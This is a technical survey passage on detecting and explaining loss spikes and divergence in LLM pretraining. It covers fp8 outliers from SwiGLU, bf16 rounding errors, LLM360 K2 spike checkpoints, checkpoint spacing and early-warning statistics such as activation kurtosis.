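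AI2 could have plotted all of this while the model was still training. It would have been a reason for concern because small activations lead to large gradients when they enter a normalisation layer. Take a vector with two entries, (3, 4). RMSNorm divides it by its root mean square, 3.54, and outputs (0.85, 1.13). The vector (0.3, 0.4) gives exactly the same output. But adding 0.1 to the first entry moves the output about nine times as far for the small vector as for the large one. The gradient measures this sensitivity, so it grows roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the activations. (Programs add a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁵, to the mean square, which stops the growth once typical entries are far below 0.003.)

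Merrill's study shows that these trends accompanied instability, but it doesn't show causation, because it covers one run and a trend that lasts the whole run will correlate with anything else that gets worse over time. AI2's later experiments with weight decay on the embeddings supported the explanation based on small activations. It is still a conjecture that outliers also contribute by causing rounding errors.

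Outliers also grow in models that train without trouble. Gallego-Feliciano (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked extreme activations through the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. The growth of these activations followed a curve with five parameters. A model's design was enough to predict how large they would eventually become quite accurately, and when they would appear less accurately. An operator would therefore need to know the normal curve for a design before treating growth as a warning.

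### Faults that a shorter test would miss

There is much better evidence that outliers cause failures in fp8, 8-bit number formats that are faster than bf16 but less precise and much narrower in range. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs*, Fishman, Chmiel and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model of the Llama 2 design in fp8. Earlier fp8 experiments had stopped at 100 billion tokens. This run looked healthy for the first 200 billion but diverged at about 220 billion, while the same model in bf16 kept improving.

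The outliers came from SwiGLU, a function that many recent models use in their feed-forward layers. For an input x and two weight vectors w₁ and w₂, it computes

SwiGLU(x) = (w₁·x) · (w₂·x) · σ(w₂·x)

where σ is close to 1 for large positive inputs. If the two vectors point in different directions, text that makes one product large usually leaves the other small. If they line up, both become large together, and two products of 30 give an output of 900. Fishman and colleagues prove that weight decay pushes the vectors towards lining up (or pointing in exactly opposite directions) once w₂·x is large for nearly all text. In one of the affected channels, the correlation between the vectors was low at first and then rose steeply between 125 and 210 billion tokens.

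This became a failure because of the number format. To fit values into fp8, the program multiplies them by a factor based on the largest value in recent steps. The largest number the more precise fp8 format can store is 448, so if the largest recent value was 4, the factor is 112. A sudden value of 40 then becomes 4,480, which the program stores as 448 and converts back to 4 when it divides by 112.

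The team tested this explanation by keeping the output of SwiGLU in bf16 and everything else in fp8, and the model no longer diverged. Because the test changed only one thing, it isolates the cause far better than most rescues of live runs do. The team then found that scaling each channel separately let them stay in fp8.

A test of 100 billion tokens could not have revealed this structural fault through the loss. Checkpoints could have revealed it earlier, since the correlation depends only on the weights, but they would have to be close enough together. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Olmo 3 7B has public checkpoints about every 4 billion tokens, and Apertus 8B, an open model from Switzerland, has them about every 210 billion. About 20 checkpoints would have fallen within the steep rise at Olmo's spacing, while at Apertus's the first would have come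 just as the rise ended.

*Apertus* (2025) reports a similar delayed failure. The team switched the 8B model to fp8 after about 8 trillion tokens, which made training 26% faster and raised the loss by only about 0.01. Training stayed stable for 300 billion tokens, so someone monitoring the first 100 billion would have had little reason to object to the switch. Then the loss rose substantially and the gradient norm became less stable, so the team rolled back and abandoned fp8 for the main run.

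Hernández-Cano, Schlag and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, looked for a signal that would shorten this wait. They measured the kurtosis of activations, without subtracting the average first:

kurtosis = mean(x⁴) / (mean(x²))²

The paper prints the variance of x² as the denominator, presumably by mistake, since that version would fall as outliers grow. For the earlier vector with ten outliers, kurtosis is about 194, compared with 3 for a bell curve, so kurtosis is much more sensitive than norm-sparsity.

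In one run that failed, the kurtosis of the queries, keys and values left its normal path after about 3 billion tokens. The gradient norm began to spike consistently at 12 billion, and the loss diverged at about 15 billion. The change in kurtosis therefore came about 12 billion tokens before the divergence, far more warning than the few steps the gradient norm gives before an ordinary spike. However, the paper illustrates this with only one failed run and one successful one, and the team knew which had failed. It doesn't report how many healthy runs would have shown the same change in kurtosis.

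Hernández-Cano and colleagues also question whether SwiGLU is the whole explanation. Their own design uses a different activation function that also grows quadratically, yet it had far smaller outliers when trained on 420 billion tokens. It differs in other ways too, including where it places its normalisation layers. The result suggests that quadratic growth is harmful only in combination with something else. It doesn't contradict Fishman and colleagues' test, which applies to the Llama design. Larger models also tended to diverge later than smaller ones of the same design, so a fixed-length test becomes less informative as models grow.

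Slow faults of this kind also occur in bf16. *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) reports a 450M model that trained normally for 25 billion tokens before its gradient norm grew a thousandfold. No NaN appeared, but the loss ended 0.2 higher than with attention in fp32. Certain gradients inside attention should add up to exactly zero, but rounding leaves a small remainder, which does more damage as the keys grow and attention becomes more concentrated. Recalculating the attention gradients of just two layers in fp32 removed nearly all of the excess.

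That check is possible on a saved checkpoint: run the same weights and text at two precisions and compare the results. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* applies the idea to the output logits z during training and records

rounding error = RMS(z in bf16 − z in fp32)

Between 512 and 1,024, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 4 apart. Two tokens whose logits differ by 2 should differ more than sevenfold in probability, but bf16 may round them to the same logit. In tests on models with 28 million weights, this rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the loss diverged. Runs that used bf16 both to calculate the output layer and to store its weights failed first, those that used it only for the calculation failed later, and those with an fp32 output layer didn't fail. Three remedies, including z-loss, kept the error small and prevented the failure. The learning rate was far above normal,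 so the timing is weak evidence about large runs, but precision clearly affected the outcome.

### The loss spikes that LLM360 saved

Very few teams have published checkpoints from inside a loss spike. The LLM360 project published them for K2, a 65B model trained in bf16 on 1.4 trillion tokens before a shorter second stage. According to LLM360's *K2 Loss Spike 2*, the first major spike began after checkpoint 160 and lasted about 34 checkpoints. The team restarted from checkpoint 160, and training returned to normal. A second spike began at checkpoint 186 of the restarted run and lasted about eight checkpoints. For every checkpoint from a spike, LLM360 also uploaded the matching one from the normal run.

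These pairs provide a control that logbooks almost never have. For the first spike, both branches start from the same weights, but only one of them spikes. A researcher could compare their activation norms, attention logits or outliers layer by layer. The comparison would be cleaner if the restarted run also used the same text in the same order, but this is unclear from LLM360's description.

The checkpoints are about 930 steps apart, though, based on the 360 first-stage checkpoints and batches of 2,040 sequences of 2,048 tokens reported in *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025). At that spacing, the first spike would have lasted some 32,000 steps, but the paper says the team let training continue for a few steps after each spike. The longer figure is more plausible, because LLM360's *K2 Spike 1* includes every second checkpoint from 160 to 178, which spans about 17,000 steps.

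The first released checkpoint after the branch point therefore comes nearly 1,900 steps later. By then the spike may have changed the weights in many ways, so the pairs are useful for studying what a damaged model looks like but poorly suited to finding the cause of the damage.

Liu and colleagues suggest that some spikes do lasting harm because clipping doesn't reduce all of their updates. Spikes usually come with large gradient norms, which clipping reduces, so the updates may do little harm. But some spikes last more than 100 steps, and on some of those steps the gradient norm is too small to trigger clipping. Testing this explanation requires a log of every step, because the whole sequence falls between checkpoints. Published studies of the K2 checkpoint pairs are hard to find. Researchers have mostly preferred the Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, which are smaller and cover more models.

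### What happens between two checkpoints

A loss spike can develop within a few steps. In an example from *SPAM* (2025), most of the layers examined in a 60M-parameter model had extreme gradients at step 196 or 197, and the loss jumped at step 198. With a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, the chance that one falls within a given two-step window is 0.2%.

Teams also delete most of the checkpoints they save. The 375B run in *K2-Horizon* saved one about every 250 steps but usually kept only one every 5,000 steps. A long spike began at step 84,114 and had not fully subsided when that branch ended at step 84,547. On a 250-step schedule, the run would have saved checkpoints during the spike at steps 84,250 and 84,500, but the normal rotation would later have deleted both. Keeping a few checkpoints from each failed branch would be an improvement and would need little extra storage.

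Gaps in the checkpoint sequence can also hide gradual changes. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) examined features in the output layer of Pythia-1B and found that 24.1% peaked early and then faded. When the analysis was repeated without the checkpoints before step 256, the share fell to 0.02%.

Public checkpoints often contain less than the ones a team uses to resume training. The final weights of the 375B model take up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per weight, compared with about 15 for Beam's full checkpoints. Two bytes leave no room for Adam's averages, which are needed for any statistic that involves the next update.

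One such statistic is critical sharpness, which Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, define as

λ = 2/η

where η is the smallest learning rate at which the next update would raise the loss. The program tries larger and smaller steps in the same direction until it finds the limit, which usually takes five or six forward passes. On the public OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, Kalra and colleagues found that sharpness kept increasing during training, as it does in small networks. In principle this shows how close a run is to taking steps that are too large, but they didn't test whether it predicts loss spikes.

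| Statistic | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Weight norms, weight outliers, alignment of SwiGLU vectors | Saved weights |
| Activation norms and kurtosis, attention and output logits, rounding error | Saved weights and a fixed set of text |
| Gradient norm of each layer at the checkpoint | Saved weights and text, ideally the original batch |
| Size of the next update, critical sharpness | Saved weights, text and Adam's averages |
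| Peak values and order of events within a spike | A live log of every step |
| Loss scale over time, skipped updates, time per step, machine faults | A live log |

Marin found that spikes in the update norm always preceded loss spikes. This pattern belongs in the fifth row, and it could not have been found from any set of ordinary checkpoints.

A team that has the full optimizer state and the original data can also replay the steps between two checkpoints and log more the second time. This takes a lot of compute, and a spike from the original run may not recur. In the 375B run, one stretch of training spiked on most replays from a nearby checkpoint but not after a rollback to an earlier one.

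Recovered activation statistics are also limited by their small samples. Merrill's 500 documents contain at most about a million tokens. If an extreme activation occurs once in ten million tokens, a sample that size has about a 10% chance of including it, whereas a live monitor that checks every batch would record it regularly. Measures based on the weights alone don't require a sample.

### Early-warning signals tested on public checkpoints

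Public checkpoints have provided at least one kind of early warning, though of new abilities rather than instability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) looked for attention heads that focus on the previous token, which should appear before a model learns to copy repeated sequences. The heads appeared before the ability in both Pythia and OLMo models. In OLMo 2, the heads had formed by 1 billion tokens and the ability was present at the 21-billion checkpoint, so the lead could be anything up to 20 billion tokens. All five Pythia models in the study acquired the ability at about the same point, and each configuration had only one run, so we can't tell from these checkpoints whether the signal would distinguish runs that acquire the ability early from those that acquire it late.

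van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, addressed the shortage of repeated runs. They trained 45 more Pythia models, so that each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights, had ten runs with different random seeds. Each run has 154 checkpoints. Two of the 410M runs had loss spikes and finished with unusually low benchmark scores.

The researchers calculated statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their norms and the spread of their singular values (how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions). They used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two bad runs entered the third state too early, never moved on to the fourth in the usual way, and later returned to earlier states. They deviated from the normal sequence long before their benchmark scores dropped.

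This method did not predict final scores early enough to serve as a useful alarm. The time spent in each state explained 99% of the variation in final scores among the ten 410M runs, but that is less impressive than it seems because the formula used five counts to fit ten runs, and two of those runs accounted for most of the variation. Predictions made partway through a run were reliable only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, when an operator would already have used 84% of the compute. The method also compares each run with others of the same size, and a team training its largest model usually has only one run at that size.
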